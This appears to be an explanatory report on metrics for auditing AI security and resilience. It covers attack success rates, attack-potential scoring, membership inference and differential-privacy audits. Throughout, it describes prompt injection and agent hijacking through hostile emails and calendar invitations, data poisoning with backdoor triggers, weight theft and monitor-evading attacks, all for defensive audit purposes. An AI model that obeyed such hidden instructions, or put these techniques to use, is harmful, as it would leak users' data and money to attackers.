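# Metrics for AI Security and Resilience, and Their Use in Audits Across Sectors

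## What AI security metrics are and what an audit does with them

AI security metrics measure how well an AI system and the organisation that runs it withstand deliberate attacks. Examples include the share of attack attempts that succeed in a test, the number of staff accounts that can copy the model, and the hours it takes to notice an intrusion. Auditors compare such metrics, along with evidence from documents and interviews, with stated requirements and report where the system falls short.

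Banks, hospitals and power companies have audited their ordinary computer systems for decades. AI systems need additional metrics because they can be attacked in additional ways. A model learns its behaviour from data, so an attacker who can influence that data, or who words an input cleverly enough, may change what the model does without breaking into any computer.

In a hypothetical example, a bank and a hospital group use the same AI assistant to read incoming messages. The bank's assistant sorts customers' emails, looks up account details and sends routine replies. The hospital group's assistant handles messages from patients and can see appointments and parts of their medical records. Both organisations have trained the underlying model further on their own old correspondence.

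### What there is to protect

At both the bank and the hospital group, the assistant could leak data from the old correspondence it learned from or from the live records it reads while it works. Both organisations also depend on the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without the owner's safeguards and monitoring. The assistant should follow the owner's intentions, not those of a stranger who sends it an email. It also has to be available, because a hospital that relies on it will have a backlog of unread messages within hours of a failure.

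*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to violate availability, integrity (roughly, correct behaviour) or privacy. For generative AI it adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting the model's help with something its owner has tried to block. Auditors may misread the term "privacy", which in this field covers the model's secrets as well as people's, so a "privacy attack" may be an attempt to copy a company's product.

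### The main attacks

Data extraction means prompting a model until it reproduces pieces of its training data. If the hospital group's assistant can reproduce a sentence from a patient's old letter, anyone allowed to chat with it might be able to read parts of that letter.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The simplest method that Vassilev and colleagues describe uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a given record. Training lowers the loss on the records the model learns from, so the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if its loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. The attacker learns only whether the record was included, but if the training set consists of patients with a rare disease, inclusion reveals that the person has the disease.

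In data poisoning, the attacker places material in the training data to change what the model learns. One variety plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice, because it takes some control over training, but they list real cases. Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 after users poisoned it in less than 24 hours. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. A stream of near-identical ransomware samples led VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, to misclassify that ransomware family. All three systems kept learning from new input after release, so outsiders could influence their training. Outsiders can also influence large language models, because developers collect training text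 from all over the web. An attacker can buy a lapsed domain that appears in a published list of training pages and put new content there.

The weights face two different threats. Weight theft means copying the file itself, through a break-in, a stolen password or a dishonest employee. In model extraction, the attacker doesn't need the file, but sends the model many questions and uses the answers to build a substitute, which will not be identical but may perform about as well on the task. Of the two, the NIST taxonomy covers only model extraction. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host a model to traditional cybersecurity. That is reasonable for researchers but risky for auditors, because an audit team that used the taxonomy as its checklist would not examine who can log in to the server.

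The remaining attacks work through inputs to the finished model. Evasion means altering an input so that the model misjudges it. The textbook case is a stop sign with small changes that a vision system reads as a speed limit; for the bank, it might be a fraudulent email worded so that the assistant files it as routine. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse, and here the attacker is normally the user. In prompt injection the user is often the victim. Someone hides instructions in material the system reads, a line in an email, say, that tells the assistant to forward the customer's last ten messages to an outside address. When the system can take actions, as this one can, the attack also goes by the name of agent hijacking. (Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly, for users who type the overriding instructions themselves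 as well, and call the hidden kind "indirect".)

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both instructions and data as text through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old way of attacking databases by typing commands into a form. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing prompt injection tools to use against AI agents. In November, NIST (2026) opened for comment a draft of the taxonomy's next edition, which concentrates on attacks on agentic systems.

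Fewer attacks target availability. Poisoned data can degrade a model until it is useless, injected instructions can stop an assistant from doing its job, and energy-latency attacks send inputs that make the model use far more computing time than normal.

### Security and resilience

The usual reference for definitions of "security" and "resilience" is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST is revising it, but the changes it has listed do not affect the security definitions. In the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST describes resilience as a system's ability to return to normal operation after a harmful and unexpected event. It also counts systems as resilient if they keep working through the event, or "degrade safely and gracefully" when they cannot. Security includes resilience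 as well as whatever an organisation does to avoid attacks and protect against them.

Protection is the bank's ability to stop a hostile email from hijacking its assistant, and resilience is its ability to limit the damage and recover when an email succeeds. If the assistant is hijacked at nine in the morning, a resilient bank might notice by ten past nine, cut off the assistant's access to accounts, move the messages to human staff and have a corrected version running by noon. Two banks whose assistants fall for the same emails can suffer very different amounts of disruption.

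Resilience matters more for AI than in some other parts of computing. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues write that no comparable proofs exist for the machine learning methods in common use, and that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. Such proofs may even be impossible. In June, NIST (2026) presented a mathematical proof, built on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, as support for moving AI security to continuous monitoring and updating. If some attack will always get through, an organisation needs to know how fast it can find that attack and recover.

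### Three kinds of metric

A test metric is a number that someone obtains by attacking the system. The commonest is the attack success rate. An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, a public collection whose contents the OECD does not vet, gives the formula:

attack success rate = (successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks) × 100%

A success rate is easy to calculate, but deciding what to count is harder, and the rate means very little unless its unit is stated. In an illustrative example, testers set 50 goals, each a wrong action they want the bank's assistant to take, and send ten hostile emails for each goal, 500 in all. Fifteen emails work, so the success rate is 3% of attempts. But if those fifteen successes are spread across twelve goals, the testers have achieved 24% of their goals, which is the figure a determined attacker cares about.

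A control metric shows how far a protective measure is in place. One example is the share of staff accounts that can copy the model weights. An auditor calculates it by counting accounts on the access list, without having to attack the system.

An operating metric is measured while the system is in use. One example is the average time taken to detect an attack. This average covers only detected attacks, so intrusions that nobody notices do not increase it.

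NIST's suggestions mix these kinds of metric. Its guidance on measuring security and resilience, which myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7* reproduces, recommends tracking red-team exercises (organised attempts to break the system), the rate of anomalous events, downtime, incident response times and "time-to-bypass" (how long an attacker needs to get past a defence). Red-team results and time-to-bypass are test metrics, and the others are operating metrics. The list has no control metric, although the same page also recommends countermeasures such as authentication and request rate limits, and an auditor could easily count how many systems have them.

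No one kind of metric can replace another, because each covers a different route into the system. Limiting access to the weights to two people is an excellent result on a control metric, but it gives no information about prompt injection, because a hostile email reaches the assistant as an ordinary message and needs no access to the server. Similarly, a test in which an assistant resists 499 of 500 hostile emails has no bearing on weight theft, since an employee can copy the weights to a portable drive without sending the assistant a message. Operating metrics are hard to interpret because different conditions can produce the same incident log. A year without recorded incidents may mean strong defences, no attackers, or monitoring that misses everything.

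### Criterion, evidence, finding

Auditors use three basic terms. An audit criterion is the stated requirement. Evidence is what the auditor collects to judge whether the organisation meets it, such as records, test results, settings and what people say in interviews. A finding is the result of comparing the two. In an illustrative case, the bank's policy states that no more than five accounts may copy the weights and that the security team must review the list every quarter. The auditor exports the list, finds seven accounts, asks for the four quarterly reviews and receives three. These are two findings, neither of which required an opinion about AI. The framework takes a related idea from the quality standard ISO 9000, which defines validation as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence", that a system meets the requirements for its intended use.

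Metrics supply evidence but not the criteria for judging it, which is where many disputes over AI audits are likely to start. A success rate of 3% is neither a pass nor a failure until someone has set a limit. NIST has declined to set one. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable because they say this depends on the application, and NIST advises organisations to use human judgement in choosing both metrics and thresholds. The limit therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as a law, a contract, a published standard or the organisation's own policy. An auditor who finds no limit can report the number but cannot say whether it is good enough.

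Who carries out the audit also matters. Internal auditors work for the organisation and can usually see everything, but they report to people who may prefer favourable findings. A customer may audit a supplier, as the hospital group might audit the company that provides its assistant. The customer has good reason to be strict, but often sees only what the supplier agrees to show. Independent auditors belong to neither side, and outsiders give their conclusions the most weight, even though the audited organisation commonly pays them.

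Auditors check separately whether a control is well designed and whether it worked over a period of time. Suppose the bank requires a member of staff to approve any payment the assistant prepares. The design looks sound, because a hijacked assistant could not move money alone. But if the auditor samples 40 payments from the past six months and finds six with no approval on record, the control did not work reliably. A control can also be carried out reliably but be poorly designed. If the quarterly review is the only thing that removes old accounts, an employee who leaves the day after a review keeps access for almost three months, even if the security team does every review on time.

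Test metrics fit this scheme less well than control metrics do. A success rate describes one version of a system on the days of the test, against the attacks the testers thought of. The supplier may replace the model a month later. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about a whole year needs repeated tests, or operating records that cover the time between tests.

### One set of measures, several sectors

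"Cross-sector" here means applying one set of measures to organisations that answer to different regulators and would suffer different harms. The bank and the hospital group use the same assistant, with the same weaknesses, but the bank answers to financial supervisors and the hospital group to health authorities. If a hostile email gets through at the bank, the likely result is a fraudulent payment, which the bank may be able to reverse or refund. At the hospital group, the same email could expose a diagnosis, which nobody can make private again, or hide a message from a patient who needs help that day. The difference is even clearer with membership inference, because the fact that someone once wrote to a cancer clinic is often more sensitive than the fact that they wrote to a large bank.

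Sectors can share a way of measuring AI security more easily than a criterion for judging the result. Two organisations in different sectors can count successful attacks in the same way and still have good reason to tolerate different numbers of them.

Current guidance favours tailoring to each organisation. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, tailors its advice on security controls to a user's answers about their system and context. NIST is taking a similar approach to evaluation. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a draft that NIST released in the summer sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. This suits an organisation that wants to know its own risks, but it makes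 results harder to compare. If the bank and the hospital group each design a test and report 3% and 5%, the difference may come from the assistants, how staff configured them, or how much effort each team put into testing.

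## Setting the scope of an audit and the attacker it assumes

The scope of an audit is what the auditors test and which attacker they assume. Two teams' success rates are hard to compare unless the teams settle both in advance.

In the running example, a supplier provides the model and its updates. The bank and the hospital group each run their own further-trained copy on their own servers. The bank's assistant can also prepare payments for staff to approve, and the hospital group's assistant can open patient records while drafting a reply. Anyone with the address can send either assistant a message.

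### The system and its version

Auditors first decide whether to test the model alone or the deployed system, which also includes filters, tools, permissions and the people who approve actions. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a flaw in a model does not always let an attacker penetrate the larger system, and that an attacker can also make the system fail through its workflow, its tools or the documents it retrieves. For example, a hostile email might get a bank's AI assistant to prepare a payment to a stranger, but a clerk may still reject the payment, so testing the model alone would overstate the danger. A fraudster might also change a supplier's account number in the database the assistant consults. The assistant would then prepare a payment to the wrong account while working as designed, and testing the model alone would miss the problem.

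The scope also has to specify the version and settings of the system being tested. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, hijacked Google's Gemini assistants by hiding instructions in emails, shared files and calendar invitations. They could make the assistant launch other apps, such as Zoom, only on Android phones, so a test on an iPhone would have missed that class of attack. The user's calendar settings also determined whether a stranger's invitation appeared in the calendar automatically.

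Settings also change after the audit. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) reviews recurring failures in evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international framework for testing the security of IT products. The failures include poorly defined scopes and products whose configuration changes after certification. If the bank gives its assistant a new tool in April, a report from March does not cover that tool.

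### The attacker and the auditor

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. If the scope defines that goal only as "manipulate the assistant", one tester might count a rude reply as a success while another counts only a payment.

Access can matter more than skill. A stranger can send the bank an email, a customer can also log in, and an engineer may be able to reach the server that holds the model weights. An audit that assumes the attacker is a stranger will miss an access list that is far too long. RAND's five-step scale of protection against weight theft defines each step by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop.

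*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) recommends assessing a system as if as little as possible were secret, a rule borrowed from cryptography. Assuming that the attacker knows little makes the results look better, but the bank's instructions to its assistant may leak, and a defence that works only while they stay hidden will then fail.

The attacker's budget covers time, money, equipment and the number of attempts. A test that stops after ten emails measures resistance only to an attacker who sends no more than ten. A sensible attacker will also take the easiest route. In *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, Breier and Hou (2026) use this to choose what to test. One attack path "dominates" another if it can cause at least the same damage and requires no more time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity or equipment. If any employee can download the model's weights from a shared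 folder, the bank should restrict access to the folder before paying to test whether a specialist could reconstruct the model from its answers.

Finally, the scope states what the auditors may see, which may differ from what the attacker sees. At the lowest level of a Common Criteria evaluation, the evaluators only search public information for known weaknesses, while at higher levels they work through the design documents. Auditors who see more can find a flaw in days when an outsider would need months, so they have to estimate the outsider's time instead of reporting their own. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, also distinguishes the evaluators' time from the attacker's, because evaluators rarely spend more than three months attacking a product and a criminal may spend longer.

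### Scoring the effort an attack needs

Evaluators of IT products use a points system called attack potential because descriptions such as "an attacker with a moderate budget" are vague. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), also the international standard ISO/IEC 18045, assigns points for five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, to find the weakness and exploit it | up to 1 day 0; 1 week 1; 2 weeks 2; 1 month 4; 2 months 7; 3 months 10; 4 months 13; 5 months 15; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
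| Expertise, meaning general technical skill | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0; restricted (shared under a confidentiality agreement) 3; sensitive (limited to certain teams) 7; critical (known to a few people) 11 |
| Window of opportunity, meaning the access needed | unlimited 0; easy (under a day) 1; moderate (under a month) 4; difficult (a month or more) 10 |
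| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

The evaluator adds up the points, and a higher total means the attack is harder to carry out. A total of 0–9 means the attack requires only "Basic" attack potential, 10–13 "Enhanced-Basic", 14–19 "Moderate", 20–24 "High" and 25 or more "Beyond High". If a manufacturer claims that its product resists attackers with High potential and an attack scoring 21 succeeds, the product fails the evaluation.

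The table below scores four attacks on the bank. All the scores are illustrative.

| Factor | Outsider with a stolen password copies the weights | Employee with access copies the weights | Expert develops a prompt injection | Anyone reuses the same prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Window | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
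| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 (High) | 7 (Basic) | 13 (Enhanced-Basic) | 0 (Basic) |

To copy model weights from a bank's server, an outsider who has stolen an engineer's password needs two months, expert skill and some knowledge of the bank's network, and must stay inside that network unnoticed for several weeks. An employee whose account can already copy the weights needs an afternoon. The weights and the server are the same in both cases, so an auditor who leaves employees out of the scope will report a rating of High when the correct rating is Basic.

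In the third column, an expert spends a month writing an email whose hidden instructions make the assistant prepare a payment to the expert's account. The expert also needs to know some of the bank's payment procedures, which the bank shares with its contractors. The window scores zero because anyone can send the bank an email at any time. Once someone posts the email online, a layman can copy it, change the account number and send it.

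These totals are less exact than they look. Common Criteria describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to choose numbers between the listed ones. Its own worked example does not follow its tables. In the example, an attacker guesses a numerical password at a terminal in about 42 hours. The attack scores 1 point in total, although the table would add another point for the "easy" access that the example assumes. The example then rates the attack below Basic, even though the Basic band starts at zero. The missing point makes no difference here, but one point can matter elsewhere, as between 13 and 14, so auditors should record the reason for every score.

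### Attack feasibility in road vehicles

Carmakers use a closely related system from ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. They rate the "attack feasibility" of each route to a harm, then combine that rating with the severity of the harm to safety, finances, operations or privacy to get a risk value from 1 to 5. Breier and Hou describe three ways of rating feasibility that the standard gives as examples.

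The first way adds up almost the same points as the Common Criteria but labels the result in the opposite direction, so "High" means that an attack is easy rather than hard. A total of 0–13 means High feasibility, 14–19 Medium, 20–24 Low and 25 or more Very Low. The time scale is also coarser, going from 4 points for up to one month to 17 for up to six months. The two-month theft of the bank's weights, which scored 20 above, would score 30 on the vehicle scale.

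The second way uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used severity score for software flaws, and the third depends only on where the attacker has to be. Breier and Hou show that both rate every attack requiring physical access as Very Low, however weak the device. For the bank, the third way would rate every prompt injection as High, because it arrives over a network, and would rate copying weights onto a portable drive in the server room as Very Low, even if fifty people had a key to the room. Neither rating would change if the bank improved its defences.

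The five factors in the points method don't cover whether anyone would notice an attack. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) tested two versions of a stealthy attack on a simulated car with automatic lane keeping. Both fed the car false readings of its position in the lane. One version relied on confidential design data and scored 21 points, or Low feasibility. The other used a statistical model fitted to recordings of the car's internal messages and scored 8, or High feasibility. Both versions pushed the car about 1.25 metres off course, and none of seven monitors raised an alarm for more than 2.4% of the attack.

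Sending random readings was just as feasible and just as harmful, so it received the same maximum risk value of 5 as the 8-point attack, although the best monitor flagged 99.9% of it. ud din and Ahmed propose a correction:

risk = 1 + impact × feasibility × share of the attack that the best monitor misses

This correction leaves the stealthy attack's risk score at 4.91 and lowers the score of the attack that used random readings to 1.01. It makes sense only if someone acts on the alarm in time. A third attack froze the position reading and carried the simulated car 64 metres off course, yet the formula lowers its risk score to 2.35 because a monitor detected most of the attack.

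### Attempts to score attacks on AI

Nassi and colleagues adapted the vehicle standard to AI assistants. They score six factors from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker, and take the average. Nearly all of their attacks share one profile: a laptop (3), a graduate's computer skills (2), an opportunity at any time (3), knowledge of the victim's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a victim who does something routine, such as asking about the day's meetings (2). The average is 2.5, which is "very likely" on their scale. After combining likelihood with impact, they rated 73% of the threats high to critical.

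The sixth factor, what the victim has to do, is useful because many prompt injections work only when someone asks the assistant to read the message. Averaging the factors is a weaker choice, because the average can stay high when one factor is hard and the other five are easy. If the same attack required inside knowledge of how Google had built the assistant, the average would fall only to 2.17, which still counts as "likely". On the Common Criteria scale, critical knowledge adds 11 points, which alone lifts an attack out of the Basic band.

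Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure an attacker's effort directly instead of relying on judgement. They poisoned half the training images of a road-sign classifier, which cut its accuracy from 94% to 6%, and recorded 21 steps of work, 1,037 seconds of computing, and processor and memory use. They found no sound way to combine seconds, megabytes and steps into one number. They did not measure how hard it would be to gain access to half of someone else's training images, which would be the main obstacle for most attackers.

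An attacker's expertise may be becoming a less useful measure. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), which scores attacks on systems built on language models, notes that ready-made exploits and the models themselves now supply much of the skill an attacker used to need, and suggests that the resources an attack requires may matter more. O'Donoghue's presentation for an industry body that certifies secure devices, *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (2026), similarly lists AI agents as a new topic in rating how long it takes to find a flaw. Knowledge of the target is harder to replace, because a chatbot can explain how prompt injection works but is unlikely to know which payments the bank's staff approve without further checks.

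### When anyone can repeat the attack

In the bank example, the score fell from 13 points to 0 although neither the assistant nor its defences had changed. This is the biggest difficulty in applying attack potential to AI, and hardware has the same problem. Breier and Hou score an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a chip's start-up check. The first attacker has to spend months finding the right position and moment for the pulse, which brings the total to 27 points, or Very Low feasibility. A later attacker with the published procedure and easy access to the same type of chip scores 11, or High feasibility.

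Repeating the chip attack still takes an expert and a pulse generator, while repeating the prompt injection takes an email account. The change in the bank's case doesn't affect its rating under the vehicle bands, since scores of 13 and 0 both count as High.

Under ENISA's guide, smartcard evaluators score the discovery of an attack and its repetition on another card separately, then add the two scores. This works reasonably well for cards because repeating a physical attack usually takes work. A prompt injection that was hard to find but is trivial to copy would keep all its discovery points, so the total would overstate how hard the attack now is. The guide partly addresses this by no longer awarding points for the effort of inventing a technique once the certification body decides that the technique is established.

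Breier and Hou go further and score every attack as if the attacker were a follower, unless evidence shows that each new target requires fresh work. They also give a device no credit for resistance its maker claims unless test results support it. Both rules suit AI systems, whose suppliers often describe their defences without publishing enough detail to check them. But almost every prompt injection then scores close to zero, so auditors cannot use the score to tell a system that was broken in an hour from one that held out for a month. They should therefore report both the first attacker's score, which measures how much work it takes to break the defences, and the follower's score, which measures how exposed the organisation is once the method is public.

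How long that exposure lasts depends on the supplier. O'Donoghue notes that connected devices, unlike most smartcards, receive regular patches. After Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks, Google added several defences, and the researchers then lowered the attacks' risk ratings to between very low and medium. Until a fix arrives, an attacker can send the same working email to every organisation that uses the model, so the hospital group and the bank may receive it on the same day.

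Scores for single weaknesses can also mislead. O'Donoghue describes an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor that chained four flaws, each of which scored only 6 to 8 points for discovery. Common Criteria warns of the opposite error, in which several flaws each look hard to exploit alone but one makes another easier to exploit. Auditors should score the whole attack path, for example from a hostile email to the transfer of money out of a bank.

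### A scope statement for the assistant

An auditor might write the following for the bank. The details are illustrative.

The auditors test a bank's deployed assistant, including the model, its input filter, email connection, customer database and payment tool, and the staff approval step. They do not test the wider payment network. The results apply to model version 4.2 with the instructions, filter settings and permissions in force on 1 March. If the bank changes any of these, the auditors must repeat the affected tests. Attacker A can send email to the bank's public address and wants either to make the bank pay money into an account that A controls or to see another customer's details. Attacker B is an engineer, or has an engineer's password, and wants to copy the model's weights. Both attackers know everything published about the model and have standard equipment. A has also read the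 assistant's instructions, has a collection of published attack emails, and is limited to one month and 500 emails. B has two months. The auditors may read the assistant's instructions, filter rules, access lists and logs, and they attack a copy of the system that contains invented customers. Under the bank's policy, no attack that scores below 14 points may succeed. The auditors report the score for a first attacker and for a follower, and apply the limit to the lower score.

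Under the seventh clause, any email that gets a payment out of the bank is likely to be a finding, because a copied email scores close to zero. Theft of the weights by an engineer who can copy them in an afternoon scores 7 points and is also a finding. Theft by the outsider who needs two months scores 20, so the auditors record it as a remaining risk that the bank has chosen to accept.

The hospital group can keep most of this text, but it has to rewrite the third clause. Its Attacker A wants to read another patient's record or make the assistant file an urgent message as routine. No staff member approves the opening of a record, so the auditors have to check whether the assistant's replies can carry patient details out of the hospital. The hospital group also has to reconsider the 14-point limit. Attack potential measures only the attacker's effort, so the same email scores the same in both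 places even though the harm differs.

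## Measuring leakage from training data and tampering with it

The bank and the hospital group trained their assistants on old correspondence, so auditors have two risks to measure. An assistant may reveal something about those letters, and an outsider may have slipped letters into the collection to change how the assistant behaves.

### How a membership inference test works

Auditors often begin with membership inference because they can set up the test so that they know the right answers. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a game. A tester trains a model on a random sample of records and holds other records back. The tester then flips a coin to choose between a training record and a held-back one, and shows the chosen record to the attacker, who can query the model and has to guess which kind it is. After many rounds,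 the tester calculates the true-positive rate, which is the share of training records the attacker correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of held-back records the attacker mistakes for training records.

Most membership inference attacks score each record and label it as training data only if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, so a single attack has a curve of results. Many researchers used to summarize this curve with balanced accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half the records come from the training data.

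Carlini and colleagues show how misleading overall accuracy can be. When they tried the simple loss attack on an image classifier, it guessed right 60% of the time, which looks like a leak. But of the 1% of images it scored as most likely to be training images, only 48% were, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no training images. The attack was mainly good at recognising images the model had never seen.

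Underestimating leakage is more dangerous than overestimating it, and average accuracy can hide a serious leak. Carlini and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Its average accuracy is the same as that of a useless attack that is right 50.05% of the time about any user. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

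In an illustrative test, the hospital group's auditors take 1,000 letters from the training data and 1,000 similar letters from outside it. The attack flags 50 of the training letters and one of the outside letters as training data, so the true-positive rate is 5% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%.

balanced accuracy = (5% + 99.9%) ÷ 2 ≈ 52%

Of the 51 letters the attack flagged, 50 were in the training data, so the attacker can be about 98% sure of each one. A manager who saw only the 52% would conclude that the attack hardly works.

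That near-certainty holds only because half of the letters in the test were training letters. Suppose the attacker instead tries all 100,000 residents of a town, 1,000 of whom have letters in the training data. At the same rates, the attack flags 50 of those 1,000 and 99 of the others, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong. An insurer checking one applicant it already suspects is closer to the first case. Auditors should report the two rates, which don't depend on the mix of records, and state what share of the records a real attacker is likely to try would be training records.

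The result also depends on how good the attack is. The loss attack does poorly partly because an easily predicted letter, such as a standard appointment reminder, has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Carlini and colleagues corrected for this with the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the letter in their training data and some without it, and records each model's loss on the letter. The losses form two bell curves, one for each group of models. The attacker then compares how likely the target model's loss is under each curve, and claims membership if the ratio is high enough. At low false-positive rates, LiRA found ten times as many training records as earlier attacks. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still describes it as widely considered the best attack at such rates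 when the attacker sees only the model's outputs. A version that needs less computation uses only reference models trained without the letter.

### Differential privacy and what an auditor can check

A membership test measures leakage after training. Differential privacy limits leakage in advance, through a mathematical guarantee about the training procedure. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, give the standard definition. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ by one record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets and every set O of possible outcomes,

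Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Adding or removing one letter can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ. If epsilon (ε) and δ are both 0, the letter makes no difference. An epsilon of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7, and an epsilon of 4 allows about 55. Developers usually obtain this guarantee by training with DP-SGD, which limits how much any one record can change the model at each step and then adds random noise to hide the remaining influence.

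An auditor can turn the definition into a test. Let D contain a particular letter, let D′ be the same data without it, and let O be all the trained models for which the attack's answer is "this letter was in the training data". The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is the false-positive rate (FPR):

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Rearranging gives the smallest epsilon that is consistent with the attack's success:

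ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR)

With the hospital group's illustrative figures and δ = 0, the bound is ln(0.05 ÷ 0.001) = ln 50, or about 3.9. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives this formula and a second one based on the attack's correct and incorrect "not in the training data" answers, then uses the larger bound. The second formula gives only 0.05 here.

The auditor's 3.9 is a lower bound, since a better attack might reveal more. A developer's proof supplies an upper bound, which holds against every attack if the proof is right and the code does what the proof describes. If the supplier claims an epsilon of 1 with δ = 0, no attack should have a true-positive rate above about 0.27% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so a measured 5% means the claim is wrong. If the supplier claims an epsilon of 8, the measurement is consistent with the claim, but the claim guarantees little protection, because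 it would allow an attack that finds more than 99.9% of the training letters at that same false-positive rate.

A low measured value is weaker evidence than a high one, because the auditor may have used a poor attack. With strong attacks, though, the measured lower bound can come close to the proven upper bound, as it did in earlier audits described in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023).

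Strictly, the two probabilities refer to many training runs with and without the same letter, and few organisations can afford to train a model hundreds of times. Testing many letters on one model is much cheaper, but *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) points out that the results for different letters are then not independent, so the simple calculation is no longer statistically sound. Methods designed for a single run account for this, but according to *Detectability without Interference* (2026) they still detect less leakage than audits that use many runs.

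Small counts can also produce absurd estimates of epsilon. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that an attack with one hit and no false alarms implies an infinite epsilon, and that two more trials could bring the bound down to zero. Auditors therefore put confidence limits on the hit and false-alarm rates before they use the formula.

*Debugging Differential Privacy* used this kind of audit to show that an algorithm with a supposedly proven guarantee was flawed. Wang and colleagues report a similar problem in widely used software. Many privacy proofs for DP-SGD describe a noisy sum over a batch of records, but the code then divides that sum by the batch size or its expected value. The divisor, and therefore the size of the noise, depends slightly on the number of records, and a model with many parameters gives an attacker many samples of that noise to compare. Wang and colleagues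 calculate that in some settings an attacker could correctly identify half of the training records with a false-positive rate below 20%, while the claimed guarantee implies a rate above 40%. They also tested four implementations, three of which rely on Meta's Opacus library, and in all four they measured more leakage than the usual proof allows. They used small datasets because an equally precise audit of a large one would take too much computing, so it is uncertain how large the problem is in a commercial model. Still, an auditor who receives a proof should ask which version of the code it covers.

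NIST's guidance on such claims is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025). It arranges the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and lists hazards that arise when developers implement the mathematics. In announcing the guidelines, NIST quoted co-author Gary Howarth as saying that "there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". Howarth also warned that small groups stand out more and may need more noise, which matters to a hospital group with a rare-disease clinic.

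Auditors should also check what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single letters with an epsilon of 1 and δ = 0, then for a patient who wrote 20 letters it weakens to an epsilon of 20, which is no protection in practice. *Canaries in the Bank* audits privacy at the user level, where neighbouring datasets differ by everything one person contributed. Patients would probably assume that a hospital's guarantee works this way.

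### Extraction rates and canaries

Membership inference requires the attacker to have the letter already. An extraction rate measures the share of tested passages that the model can be made to reproduce, which patients are more likely to worry about. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe the standard test in *Extracting books from production language models*. The tester takes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and counts a success only if the model reproduces the other 50 exactly.

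This test can understate the risk because it normally allows only one attempt. If a passage has probability q of appearing on each attempt, the probability of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^n. A passage that appears 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. An exact-match rule can also understate the risk, because a patient's letter counts as safe if the model reproduces it with one comma changed.

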